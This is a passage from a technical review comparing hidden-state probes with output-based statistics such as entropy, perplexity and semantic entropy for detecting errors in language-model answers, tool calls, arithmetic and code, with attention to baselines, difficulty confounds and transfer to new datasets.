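Yuan and colleagues suggest that models of intermediate size make fewer and less systematic errors, which are harder to separate with a linear probe. Truncated answers may be a simpler explanation. The largest Qwen model solved fewer problems than the smallest one, which would be very surprising if both had room to finish. The written reasoning was limited to 512 tokens. A model that hits the limit stops in mid-calculation, gets no credit, and leaves a last token that looks nothing like the end of a finished answer. A probe could detect that difference without using any information about the mathematics.

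The paper doesn't report how many solutions were cut off, so this is a guess. If correct, it would help explain why 10 training problems were enough for an AUROC of 0.917. On multiple-choice science questions, probes trained on that subject scored only 0.54 for the 3-billion-parameter model and 0.69 for the 7-billion one.

Question difficulty is the other likely contributor. To control for it, Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. For the 3-billion-parameter model, 18 problems had both right and wrong solutions, and the wrong ones had probe scores 0.55 standard deviations higher on average. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95. The gap was 0.13 standard deviations for the 14-billion-parameter model, and for the DeepSeek model, wrong solutions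 scored slightly lower than right ones.

The same weakness appears when the probe has to choose among solutions. From 12 sampled solutions per problem, the 3-billion-parameter model's probe picked a correct one 62 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for a random pick and 75 per cent for a majority vote. At least one solution was correct for 88 per cent of the problems, and a probe that could tell right solutions from wrong ones for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.95 would come close to that figure. This probe is probably detecting largely whether the model is likely to fail on the problem at all.

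The hidden state at the end of the first step predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier given only the words of that step. Yuan and colleagues interpret the difference as knowledge that the model conceals. But the hidden state can include information from the whole problem through attention. The classifier lacks that information, so it can't estimate difficulty nearly as well. The paper's table for this experiment also lists 0.800 for the probe at the end of the full solution, on 89 examples from the same model, without explaining the difference from 0.953.

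### Whether the error signal can correct errors

Yuan and colleagues call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" because they couldn't use it to improve the answers, either by choosing among samples or through three interventions.

- They subtracted the probe's direction from the hidden states during generation. Accuracy rose by at most 3 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 4 for the 7-billion one, and the strongest setting cost the smaller model 6 points.
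- They asked the model to review its solution. Doing so every time lowered accuracy by 3 points for both models. Doing so only when the answer really was wrong raised it by 1 point.
- They replaced hidden states in a new attempt with states from a correct solution, or mixed the two. With an equal mixture, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65 per cent to zero.

These failures don't show whether the model uses the signal. States from one solution don't fit the text of another, so mixing them could ruin the output whether or not the model uses the error signal. The first intervention also used the probe's weights, and in Lee and colleagues' experiment, probe weights changed the model's behavior much less than the mean shift did. Nobody has tried the mean shift on these reasoning chains.

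In one contrary result from the third experiment, subtracting the error direction raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 33 to 47 per cent. These percentages are consistent with a test of only 15 problems, in which case the number of correct answers rose from five to seven.

### Tool calls

A tool call is easier to grade than a paragraph because a program can check it against the correct function and arguments. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* uses 750 requests from a public benchmark and 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The errors range from unreadable syntax to a plausible argument with the wrong value. The analysis excludes four models that made too many errors. For the others, it trains a logistic regression on the last token of the call at every fifth layer. It then compares this probe with the call's perplexity, which depends only on output probabilities.

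Most probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers, and probes on the 70-billion-parameter models scored about 0.06 higher than probes on models with about 8 billion. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 on the smaller models, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between models, and 0.80 on the larger ones. Perplexity therefore comes much closer to matching the probes on large models, while its usefulness on small ones depends heavily on the model.

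The benchmark gives the probes an advantage that has little to do with detecting errors. It contains 600 requests for Python tools and 150 for Java or JavaScript tools, and the models fail far more often on Java and JavaScript. For Llama-3.3-70B, those two languages accounted for 54 of the 79 errors but only 96 of the 671 correct calls. A detector that recognized only the programming language would have an AUROC of 0.77. A trained probe can learn this pattern from its labels, whereas perplexity can benefit only if the model is also less confident in those languages.

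A second dataset gives more convincing results because it contains only Python calls. On 35,781 requests, probes for five models with 8 billion parameters scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The probes did almost as well when the only errors were wrong values of the right type, which ordinary software checks tend to miss. The study gives no perplexity results for this dataset.

The researchers also tested whether a probe can detect kinds of error it was not trained on. They trained probes on wrong values, missing arguments and syntax errors, tested them on unnecessary calls, invented names and type errors, and then swapped the two groups. For many models, AUROC stayed above 0.75 in both directions, and larger models did better. The programming language could help the probes here too, since it is the same clue for every kind of error. When the researchers trained probes for wrong values on one of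 the two datasets and tested them on the other, AUROC peaked at about 0.70 to 0.75.

A probe's AUROC also depends on which errors its model makes. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.90 to 0.95, and those on Hermes-3, a version of the same base model trained for tool use, scored 0.72 to 0.83. An argument had the wrong type in 37 per cent of the Instruct model's calls, compared with 5 per cent of Hermes-3's. Probes probably learn to detect one frequent, uniform mistake more easily than a mixture of rare ones.

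Probes with these AUROCs still raise many false alarms. To catch 90 per cent of errors, the probes on 70-billion-parameter models flagged about 34 per cent of correct calls, and those on the smaller models flagged 50 to 60 per cent. If one call in ten is wrong, a probe on a large model would raise about 396 alarms in 1,000 calls, of which 306 would be false.

### Arithmetic

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied a much narrower task, where it is possible to see what information the detector uses. They asked Gemma 2 2B to add pairs of three-digit numbers and took the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes its answer. Almost every error was in the hundreds digit, so they focused on it.

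One probe was trained to predict the digit the model was about to write, and another to predict the correct digit. Both were right more than 90 per cent of the time in the last layers. If their predictions differ, the model is probably about to make a mistake, so comparing them gives an error detector. The best detectors were about 95 per cent accurate on a set with equal numbers of right and wrong sums.

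The simplest linear method, a linear regression that predicts the digit from one weighted sum, performed poorly at every layer. The hidden states for the ten digits lie roughly on a circle, and along a circle any weighted sum rises and then falls, so it can't increase steadily from 0 to 9. A logistic regression with a separate weighted sum for each digit worked, and so did a probe that projects the state onto a plane and predicts the digit from the angle.

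A single linear probe may also be unable to compare two digits. Suppose that the written digit and the correct digit are each 5 or 6, that all four combinations are equally common, and that the hidden state is the sum of one vector for each digit. The average state is then the same for right and wrong answers, and every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5. None of the five detectors that Sun and colleagues tried was a single linear probe for correctness, so their results leave open whether one would have worked. Real errors may follow patterns, such as a forgotten carry, that a linear probe could detect.

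They also did not test an entropy or log-probability baseline. Such a simple baseline might have detected many of the same errors, because a model that is uncertain between two digits would split its next-token probability between them.

If the detector's 95 per cent accuracy holds equally for right and wrong sums, most of its alarms in ordinary use would be false, because the model gets only about 1 per cent of these sums wrong. In 10,000 sums, the detector would catch 99 of the 104 expected errors and raise 495 false alarms.

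Detectors trained on plain sums also worked inside word problems. They were about 85 per cent accurate when the model wrote its steps as equations. When it reasoned in ordinary sentences, the best detector reached 72 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Sun and colleagues then used one detector to decide which steps the model should redo. It flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. With the best prompts, the model corrected about 12 per cent of the wrong steps and left all 22 correct ones unchanged. Yuan and colleagues' models lost accuracy when they reviewed every solution in full. Asking the model to redo a single step may therefore be safer, although it left most of the flagged errors uncorrected.

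## What hidden states add when the statistics are also fitted to labels

Many of the large gaps described so far are between a probe trained on error labels and a statistic that used no labels. Five studies from 2026 make the comparison fairer by also training a classifier on the statistics, using the same labels. Most of the gap then disappears, although hidden states often still add something.

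### Three statistics for every token

Chain-of-Embedding shows why labels help. Its CoE-R score combines the distances and angles between hidden states at neighboring layers, with signs fixed in advance. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Srey and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.65 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.32 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the score tended to rank the larger model's answers in the wrong order. A logistic regression fitted to labels on the same two features had a consistently higher AUROC. Such a regression fits little more than the signs and relative weight of its two inputs, so the improvement comes from the labels.

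Their own method, SIVR (Sequential Internal Variance Representation), computes three statistics for every token of the answer. Two of them are output entropy and circular variance. The third, generalized variance, is

*log det(Σ + αI)*

where Σ is the covariance of the token's hidden states across layers. EigenScore uses nearly the same formula, but applies it to several answers instead of to the layers of one token. Srey and colleagues then train a one-block transformer to predict from the whole sequence of statistics whether the answer is wrong. In the sentence "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", generalized variance starts high, settles, and jumps at "Portugal", which is the mistake. An average over the sentence would hide the jump.

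On Llama-3.1-8B, SIVR had an average AUROC of 0.809 over 12 datasets, compared with 0.767 for SAPLMA, 0.670 for output entropy, 0.572 for CoE-C and 0.472 for CoE-R. SIVR also uses the ten leading principal components of the hidden states, so this result doesn't show that statistics work better than hidden states.

On Ministral-8B, the same network averaged 0.763 with only the three statistics, 0.755 with only the full hidden states, and 0.781 with the statistics and the ten components. A typical dataset has about 200 test answers, so the 0.008 difference between the first two could easily be chance, and the three statistics did about as well as the thousands of numbers per token in the hidden states. Output entropy was important, since the other two statistics reached only 0.713 without it.

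The gain from labels is harder to separate from the gain from keeping every token. Raw entropy, averaged over tokens, reached 0.660 on Ministral-8B. The network with three statistics scored 0.103 higher, but it was also trained on labels and used two more statistics and the order of the tokens. None of the tested variants averages the statistics before training, which would have isolated the value of the order. For hidden states, keeping every token seems to matter little, because the network did only slightly better than SAPLMA, which uses only the last token.

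The type of network mattered more than the choice between statistics and hidden states. Replacing the transformer with a recurrent network lowered SIVR's average from 0.781 to 0.738. The combined input did worse with the recurrent network than the three statistics did with the transformer.

Srey and colleagues also trained detectors on one question-answering dataset and tested them on another. The table gives average AUROCs for Ministral-8B over seven datasets, with untrained entropy for comparison.

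| Input | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Three statistics | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Three statistics and ten hidden-state components | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Output entropy, no training | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Training helped only when the test questions came from the same dataset as the training questions. On a different dataset, raw entropy beat all three trained detectors. The detector that used only hidden states got worse by the largest margin. Its AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.82 to about 0.38, so it tended to rate right answers as more likely to be wrong than the answers that were wrong. Srey and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain more information about the particular task, which makes it easier for a detector to learn patterns that don't carry over to other datasets.

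SIVR also often misses a single wrong name in a fluent answer because the statistics change too little to raise an alarm. Its own example doesn't show this weakness. Correct answers with rare technical terms can cause false alarms.

### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

Instead of asking which input is better, one can ask how much hidden states improve a detector that already has everything else. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built such a baseline from five kinds of information:

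- which answer the model gave
- its length and format
- its text
- output statistics, such as entropy and the agreement between sampled answers
- the prompt

They trained a logistic regression on each of the five kinds of statistic and a further regression to combine the five scores. They then added a sixth score, from a probe on the hidden state about 70 per cent of the way through the model, and measured the change. They decided on the main analysis before looking at the labels.

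In one task, the model must name the entry in a cybersecurity catalog that matches a description. In the other, it answers multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Task | Model | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalog entries | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Catalog entries | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
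| Multiple choice | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

All four gains are statistically distinguishable from zero. The paper's abstract gives gains of about 0.004 and 0.039. The second comes from a version whose baseline could also use the full text of Llama's response. Llama usually explains its choice, so this text raised the baseline from 0.747 to 0.769 and reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039. Qwen usually writes only a letter, and its gain hardly changed.

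The catalog task is a poor test of error detection. Li and colleagues count a response as wrong only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong entry counts as correct. Invented identifiers can also appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier can memorize them. A classifier that used only the identifiers reached 0.983 for Qwen.

With baselines this close to 1, the gains also had to be small. Hidden states closed 14 per cent of the remaining gap to a perfect score for both models on catalog entries, and 16 and 24 per cent on multiple choice. The two tasks differ much less when measured this way.

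For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the study found that a logistic regression on six output statistics scored about 0.826, almost the same as the 0.829 of a probe on 3,584 hidden-state coordinates. When Li and colleagues removed the six statistics from the baseline, its score fell to 0.568 and the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257. A study that omitted output statistics could therefore have reported a gain about nine times as large from the same hidden states.

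The gain also depends on how the detector uses the hidden states. Replacing the linear probe with a network of SAPLMA's design reduced Qwen's multiple-choice gain from 0.029 to 0.005, which is not distinguishable from zero. Many of the network's training runs had not converged, so the drop may be due more to the training than to the design.

Other work also finds that probes and outputs share much of their information. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) reports that controlling for output confidence removes an average of 60 per cent of the probe signal across 14 models. How much remains depends on the model's architecture and training.

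### A large gain over a weak baseline

The gain from hidden states can be much larger when the output baseline is weaker and uses no labels. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 labeled questions to compute the average difference between the hidden states of right and wrong answers. They used this difference as a direction for choosing among the options in new multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the direction picked the right option 61 per cent of the time for Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 41 per cent for picking the option whose text the model assigned the highest probability. On TruthfulQA, the direction was right 72 to 81 per cent of the time across five models, compared with 29 to 40 per cent for text probability.

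Armstrong and colleagues also used the direction to classify single answers as right or wrong. Its AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for text probability. A logistic regression trained on the same 50 questions came within 2.1 percentage points of the direction's accuracy in picking the right option.

But only the direction was fitted to labels, so these comparisons can't show how much of the gain comes from the hidden states. The probability of an option's text also depends on its length and wording as well as on whether it is right. A stronger baseline would show the model all the options and compare the probabilities of their letters, or train a classifier on output statistics from the same 50 questions. The gain on TruthfulQA is especially hard to interpret, because a model can assign high probability to the dataset's popular myths and a direction trained on labels can exploit differences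 in wording between right and wrong answers.

### Four kinds of signal with the same training

Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, trained the same type of network on four inputs:

- the hidden state at one layer
- five statistics of the next-token probabilities
- the size of each layer's contributions to the residual stream, and their effect on the score of the token the model wrote
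- the entropy and total weight of attention between the question, the answer and any supporting passage

All the networks had the same labels and could use every token, so any difference between them comes from the input. Hidden states were clearly the best single input. Liu and colleagues then combined several networks into a detector called BEATRICE.

The table gives AUROCs for Qwen3.5-9B answering without a supporting passage. Liu and colleagues trained the detectors on questions that require several facts, and used PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA only for testing. Semantic entropy, one of the baselines, groups ten sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

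| Detector | Error labels | Training datasets, new questions | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | No | 0.689 | 0.819 | 0.762 | 0.754 |
| Semantic entropy | No | 0.790 | 0.876 | 0.758 | 0.917 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.795 | 0.889 | 0.785 | 0.843 |
| Network on hidden states | Yes | 0.834 | 0.917 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| BEATRICE | Yes | 0.839 | 0.924 | 0.814 | 0.874 |

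EigenScore was well above chance here, unlike in the tests on supplied answers, because these tests use the model's own answers. Semantic entropy uses no labels, yet it was nearly as good as SAPLMA on the training datasets and much better on TriviaQA. However, it requires ten extra answers per question.

The network on hidden states beat SAPLMA by 0.039 on the training datasets. Reading every token may have helped considerably here, unlike in Srey and colleagues' test, but the two detectors also differ in other ways. Adding the other signals raised the score by only another 0.005. The gain was similarly small when the model had a supporting passage, where the network on hidden states scored 0.929 and BEATRICE 0.932. On the three datasets not used for training, Liu and colleagues report significant gains of 0.016 to 0.021 from the combination.

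They also report that the weaker signals correctly classify a third to a half of the examples the hidden-state network gets wrong, and take this as evidence that the signals complement each other. But random guessing would correctly classify about half of those examples. The improvement from combining the signals is better evidence, but it is small.

These results may somewhat overstate how well all the detectors work. A language model graded each answer three times with different prompts, and Liu and colleagues kept only the answers that got the same grade each time. That makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many borderline cases.

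### A probe and fitted entropy on physics problems

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) compared a probe with an entropy classifier trained on the same labels. The goal was to detect when a model's confidence depends on irrelevant details, rather than when its answer is wrong. One problem is to find the kinetic energy of an object, and its text also mentions the floor area of the laboratory. Changing the area from 10 to 80 square meters reduced the probability Qwen2.5-7B assigned to the correct answer by almost two thirds, although the model still answered correctly.

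Each problem has four versions that differ only in the irrelevant detail, and a computer algebra program proves that the detail can't affect the answer. Mishra and colleagues label a problem as sensitive if changing the detail multiplies the probability of the correct answer by 0.61 or less. They tested the detectors on 135 problems, 70 of them sensitive. The probe used the hidden state at the last prompt token, averaged over the four versions.

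The probe had an AUROC of 0.760, the entropy classifier 0.727, and a classifier that used only the words of the prompt 0.651. The probe's advantage over the word classifier looks substantial, but its advantage over the entropy classifier is 0.033, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the study can't tell which of those two is better. If the true difference were 0.033, an interval that just excludes zero would require roughly 1,400 problems. The comparison also slightly favors the probe, because its score comes from the best of 28 layers.

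Adding hidden states to a combination of nine other measurements raised AUROC by 0.067, from 0.705 to 0.772. The interval for this gain also includes zero, but only barely. The nine measurements together did worse than entropy alone, probably because 135 problems were too few to fit them well. With hidden states added, the combination did better than entropy alone by 0.045.

On other measures, neither detector is consistently better. The probe's probabilities had a slightly lower average squared error, 0.204 compared with 0.214 for entropy. But when each detector's threshold gave false alarms on 10 per cent of stable problems, the probe missed 71 per cent of sensitive problems and entropy missed 64 per cent.

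A different probe, trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly, reached an AUROC of 0.766 on the same task. The problems on which irrelevant details affect the model are often hard for it, so both probes may partly measure difficulty. The sensitivity probe's AUROC was still 0.738 after Mishra and colleagues removed the part of its score that the correctness probe could explain, so difficulty doesn't seem to account for all of its performance.

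### Hard questions and wrong answers

Difficulty matters most for probes that predict success before the model has written anything. *No Answer Needed* trains such probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On other knowledge datasets, the probes predict success better than the model's stated confidence and better than methods without access to its internals.

A probe of this kind uses only the hidden state at the end of the prompt, which is the same each time the model answers a given question. If the model answers the question five times, all five answers get the same score. The score can be used to predict whether the model is likely to fail on that question, but not to separate right answers from wrong ones.

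A baseline that uses information about question difficulty may do almost as well as a probe of hidden states. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with predictions made from the prompt, including one that uses the question's category. The model's success rate ranged from 20 to 62 per cent across the three categories. Hidden states raised prediction accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over all questions. They raised it by 3.0 points within one category and lowered it by 2.5 within another. These changes are no larger than the variation of 3 to 6 points between parts of the data.

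Kirin's study of the looped model Ouro shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. On the second set of 1,164 logic questions, hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning raised AUROC by 0.153 over a baseline of token confidence alone. When Kirin added six facts about each question, such as prompt length and the number of proof steps, the baseline's AUROC rose to 0.681, almost the same as the 0.683 of hidden states alone.

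Together they reached 0.734, a gain of 0.053 (95 per cent interval −0.006 to 0.109). Whether the interval excludes zero depends on the arbitrary order in which the software breaks ties when it divides the questions into folds. It excluded zero in 16 of 31 random orders. The baseline is stronger than a detector in real use could be, because one of the six facts is which option is correct. Kirin included that fact because the hidden states contained the same information.

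Earlier versions of the study used PCA to compress 24,576 hidden-state coordinates together with a handful of other features. This left the other features with almost no influence; they received 0.011 per cent of the weight in the first 170 questions. The "combined" detector was therefore almost identical to the probe on hidden states and couldn't show what the two inputs achieved together. Kirin now compresses only the hidden states and adds the other features afterwards.

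The probe ranked right answers above wrong ones to the same question 74 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the fitted baseline on the same pairs. Difficulty can't explain the probe's success, and the baseline's low score is not surprising, because the facts about the question are the same for both answers. In this comparison, the hidden states contain information that the fitted baseline lacks.

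But the text contains the same information. A simple classifier that used the words of the same 48 tokens ranked 75 per cent of the pairs correctly. Both detectors may mostly respond to haste. The wrong answer came first in 78 per cent of the 237 pairs in the second set. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 76 per cent of those pairs and in 52 per cent of the rest. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so haste is a plausible explanation that still needs a separate test.

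The within-question result has also not been clearly replicated elsewhere. The probe ranked 53 per cent of 253 pairs correctly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 57 per cent of 102 pairs on a second version of Ouro. Both results are compatible with chance. The second version had often written very little reasoning when the probe made its prediction, which may have made the task harder.

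Kirin also tested whether the early probe helps the system decide when to withhold an answer. If the model has already answered the question several times, a baseline that uses the agreement among those answers does equally well without the probe.

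## Tests on new datasets and altered inputs

A probe learns its direction from one set of training examples, and that direction can be wrong for new questions, a new answer format or a new kind of error. A fixed formula has no learned direction, and in the tests of SIVR, for example, raw output entropy beat every trained detector when the questions came from a different dataset. But a formula can also be weak on new data, or even rate correct answers as more likely to be wrong than actual errors.

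### When the error direction turns

Suppose a probe's weights form a vector of length 1, and the noise in the new data has variance 1 in every direction. Errors in the new data shift the hidden state by a vector of length *r*, at an angle θ to the probe's weights. Only the part of the shift that lies along the weights changes the score, so the formula is the same as for a norm that acts as a probe:

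*AUROC = Φ( r cos θ / √2 )*

With a shift of length 2, a probe that points along the shift has an AUROC of 0.92. Lee and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.12 between the mean shifts of different datasets. If the cosine between the probe and the new shift is 0.12, the separation falls from 2 to 0.24 and the AUROC to 0.57. If the cosine is negative, the old probe ranks errors below correct answers. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) proves the same relation for a probe trained to separate squares from circles among red shapes and then tested on blue ones.

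The cosine is a less reliable guide when the noise is uneven across coordinates. For example, probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, 0) have a cosine of only 0.20. But if the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 in the new data and the second 0.01, the second hardly affects the scores, and the two probes' scores have a correlation of 0.999. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) therefore weights the cosine by the covariance of the new data, which makes it equal to the correlation between the probes' scores. On ten truthfulness datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, the plain cosine explained 44 per cent of the variance in AUROC on other datasets, and the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent.

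The weighted cosine can't be used to predict problems on new data, because calculating it requires a second probe trained on labels from that data. The plain cosines between Lee and colleagues' datasets give a reason to expect problems, but they don't show how severe those problems will be.

### What detectors learned from RAGTruth

In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) first examined what detectors exploit on their own dataset, RAGTruth. It has three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news and describing a business from structured data. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86 per cent of its business descriptions, 52 per cent of its answers and 46 per cent of its summaries. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else has an AUROC of 0.712, compared with published figures of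 0.704 for SAPLMA and 0.733 for ReDeEP. ReDeEP combines attention to the source text with a measure of how much the feed-forward layers change the model's predictions.

Most of ReDeEP's apparent ability to detect errors disappears when each task is scored separately. It scored 0.636 on answers, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. A linear probe scored 0.795 on the three tasks together but only 0.64 to 0.69 on each one. Another linear probe identified the business descriptions perfectly from the last token's hidden state, so a detector could have raised its combined score by recognizing the task rather than the errors.

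Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on the model's own answers to SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The linear probe fell from 0.795 to 0.514 and SAPLMA from 0.749 to 0.552. A linear probe trained on SQuAD reached 0.686, so the hidden states contained a usable signal. Transfer was no better within RAGTruth, where linear probes trained on one task and tested on another averaged 0.52.

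The reported AUROCs may somewhat understate the linear probe's performance. They are almost identical to its average recall over the two classes, which would happen if the researchers had computed AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores. A probe that ranked SQuAD answers fairly well but flagged nearly all of them would then still score about 0.5. SAPLMA did almost as badly, and its figures don't show this pattern, so a misplaced threshold probably doesn't fully explain the poor results.

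The study does not test norms or entropy. ReDeEP is the closest it comes to a fixed formula, but ReDeEP has settings that need tuning for each dataset. On Dolly, another set of tasks with source texts, its AUROC for Llama-3-8B was 0.622 when the settings were tuned on Dolly and 0.501 when they were tuned on RAGTruth. A formula with adjustable settings can therefore fail on new data much as a probe does.

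A cue learned from one dataset can also reverse in another. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines truth probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023, comparing them with a classifier that uses only the words of a statement. After training on statements that one number is larger than another, the word classifier got every statement about smaller numbers wrong, because the patterns that had gone with truth now went with falsehood. On the same statements, the published probes were right 7 per cent of the time for Llama-2-13B and 55 per cent for Llama-2-70B. But some learned directions do carry over to very different material. Probes trained on both kinds of comparison were 97 per cent accurate on Spanish–English translations, compared with 49 per cent for the word classifier.

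Whether a learned direction carries over to a new dataset seems to depend on how similar the tasks are. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) finds that a direction learned from science questions helps Qwen and Gemma models on other factual multiple-choice questions but makes their choices worse on tests of commonsense coherence.

### Code in another language or from another benchmark

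*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* compares probes and output signals under the same changes in the data. Two models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write up to ten programs for each problem and then judge each program by answering "yes" or "no". The probe uses the hidden state just before that answer. The output signal, confidence, is the probability of "yes" when predicting whether the program is correct, and the probability of the model's verdict when predicting whether that verdict is correct.

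The researchers changed either the programming language (Python, C++ or Java) or the benchmark. LiveCodeBench contains competition problems, and BigCodeBench contains practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives AUROCs.

| Target | Training and test data | Qwen: confidence | Qwen: probe | gpt-oss: confidence | gpt-oss: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Same language | 0.759 | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.859 |
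| Program | Different languages | 0.755 | 0.790 | 0.691 | 0.693 |
| Program | LiveCodeBench, then BigCodeBench | 0.650 | 0.656 | 0.648 | 0.575 |
| Program | BigCodeBench, then LiveCodeBench | 0.815 | 0.697 | 0.721 | 0.690 |
| Verdict | Same language | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.542 | 0.774 |
| Verdict | Different languages | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.668 |
| Verdict | LiveCodeBench, then BigCodeBench | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.598 | 0.478 |
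| Verdict | BigCodeBench, then LiveCodeBench | 0.669 | 0.516 | 0.544 | 0.476 |

The probes' scores fell by 0.09 to 0.17 when they were tested on a new language. This removed most of their lead on program correctness, but gpt-oss's verdict probe stayed well ahead of confidence. When the benchmark changed, confidence did better than the probes in seven of the eight comparisons.

Confidence performed about the same whichever language supplied the training data. This was almost guaranteed, because the method has only one adjustable constant and the averages cover the same test languages. Its performance still depends on the test data. For Qwen's programs, it scored 0.815 on LiveCodeBench and 0.650 on BigCodeBench.

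Much of the probes' performance comes from detecting how difficult the problem is. For Qwen, a probe on the last token of the problem, before any program exists, scored 0.755 across languages. It ranked a correct program above an incorrect one for the same problem only 53 per cent of the time, close to chance.

The researchers looked for a six-dimensional part of the hidden state that controls the verdict, meaning that copying this part from one program's run into another's also transfers the verdict. A probe restricted to this part held up better than the ordinary probe on Qwen's verdicts in new languages, scoring 0.728 compared with 0.668. Probes restricted to random six-dimensional parts scored at most 0.61, so having fewer dimensions doesn't explain the gain. For gpt-oss, the restricted probe did slightly worse than the ordinary one.

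### Fixed statistics on the same new data

The code study also tests an activation statistic, EigenScore. EigenScore gives one score per problem, so the target here is whether at least half of the model's programs for a problem are correct. The probes in this table were trained on a different benchmark or language than the test problems.

| Model | Test problems | EigenScore | Confidence | Probe |
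|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | BigCodeBench | 0.658 | 0.670 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3-Coder | LiveCodeBench | 0.504 | 0.872 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-Coder | New language | 0.528 | 0.775 | 0.803 |
| gpt-oss | BigCodeBench | 0.518 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| gpt-oss | LiveCodeBench | 0.660 | 0.692 | 0.759 |
| gpt-oss | New language | 0.586 | 0.615 | 0.676 |

EigenScore needs no training data that could become outdated, but the probe still beat it in five of the six rows. Correct programs can differ a lot from each other, which may be why the spread that EigenScore measures is a poor sign of failure in code.

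For factual writing, the results are more even. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, had three models write about 500 people, places, books and other subjects, and split the texts into single claims. They compared three groups of detectors on eight kinds of subject:

- probes trained on seven question-answering benchmarks
- probes trained on 256 labeled claims from biographies
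- scores without training, including output entropy, semantic entropy and EigenScore

No group of detectors was consistently best. On Qwen3-8B, some benchmark-trained probes were among the strongest detectors, while on Gemma and Llama the untrained scores were often as good or better. Several detectors performed close to chance on some subjects.

Srey and colleagues also trained probes on 19 kinds of input. Full hidden states and attention features were among the best inputs on familiar datasets, but their lead shrank on new ones. Some compact inputs, such as the ten highest next-token probabilities, kept more of their performance. *TriLens* (2026) reports a similar advantage for entropies computed at every layer and fitted to labels. On the benchmarks used for training, the entropies averaged 0.907 and SAPLMA averaged 0.778. Across 12 pairs of different training and test benchmarks, the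 entropies fell less, to 0.848, while SAPLMA fell to 0.678.

These two results support using simpler inputs, but the detectors still learned their weights from labels, so the results don't support label-free formulas. None of these studies tests a raw norm or a coordinate entropy on new data, so we don't know whether those statistics hold up better than a probe.

### Wrong answers that a model repeats

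New data can also contain a different mix of errors. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if a model's standard answer is wrong and 15 random samples all match its meaning. In the Qwen and Llama families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A detector that misses self-consistent errors may therefore miss a growing share of all errors as models improve.

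Tan and colleagues built separate test sets for the two kinds of error, with equal numbers of errors and correct answers. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four models and two question sets, SciQ and TriviaQA. The probes are small neural networks with SAPLMA's design.

| Detector | Varying errors | Repeated errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, same question set | 0.909 | 0.807 | 0.10 |
| Probe, other question set | 0.886 | 0.749 | 0.14 |
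| Model's probability that its answer is true | 0.788 | 0.664 | 0.12 |
| Log-probability | 0.754 | 0.563 | 0.19 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.882 | 0.463 | 0.42 |

Semantic entropy matched the probes on varying errors but did slightly worse than chance on repeated ones. Tan and colleagues chose the repeated errors because the model's sampled answers agreed, and semantic entropy uses agreement as a sign of correctness. If every error has zero entropy and a tenth of the correct answers have positive entropy, the AUROC is 0.45. The drop is therefore partly a result of how they selected the errors. The other detectors don't compare samples, so their losses are more informative.

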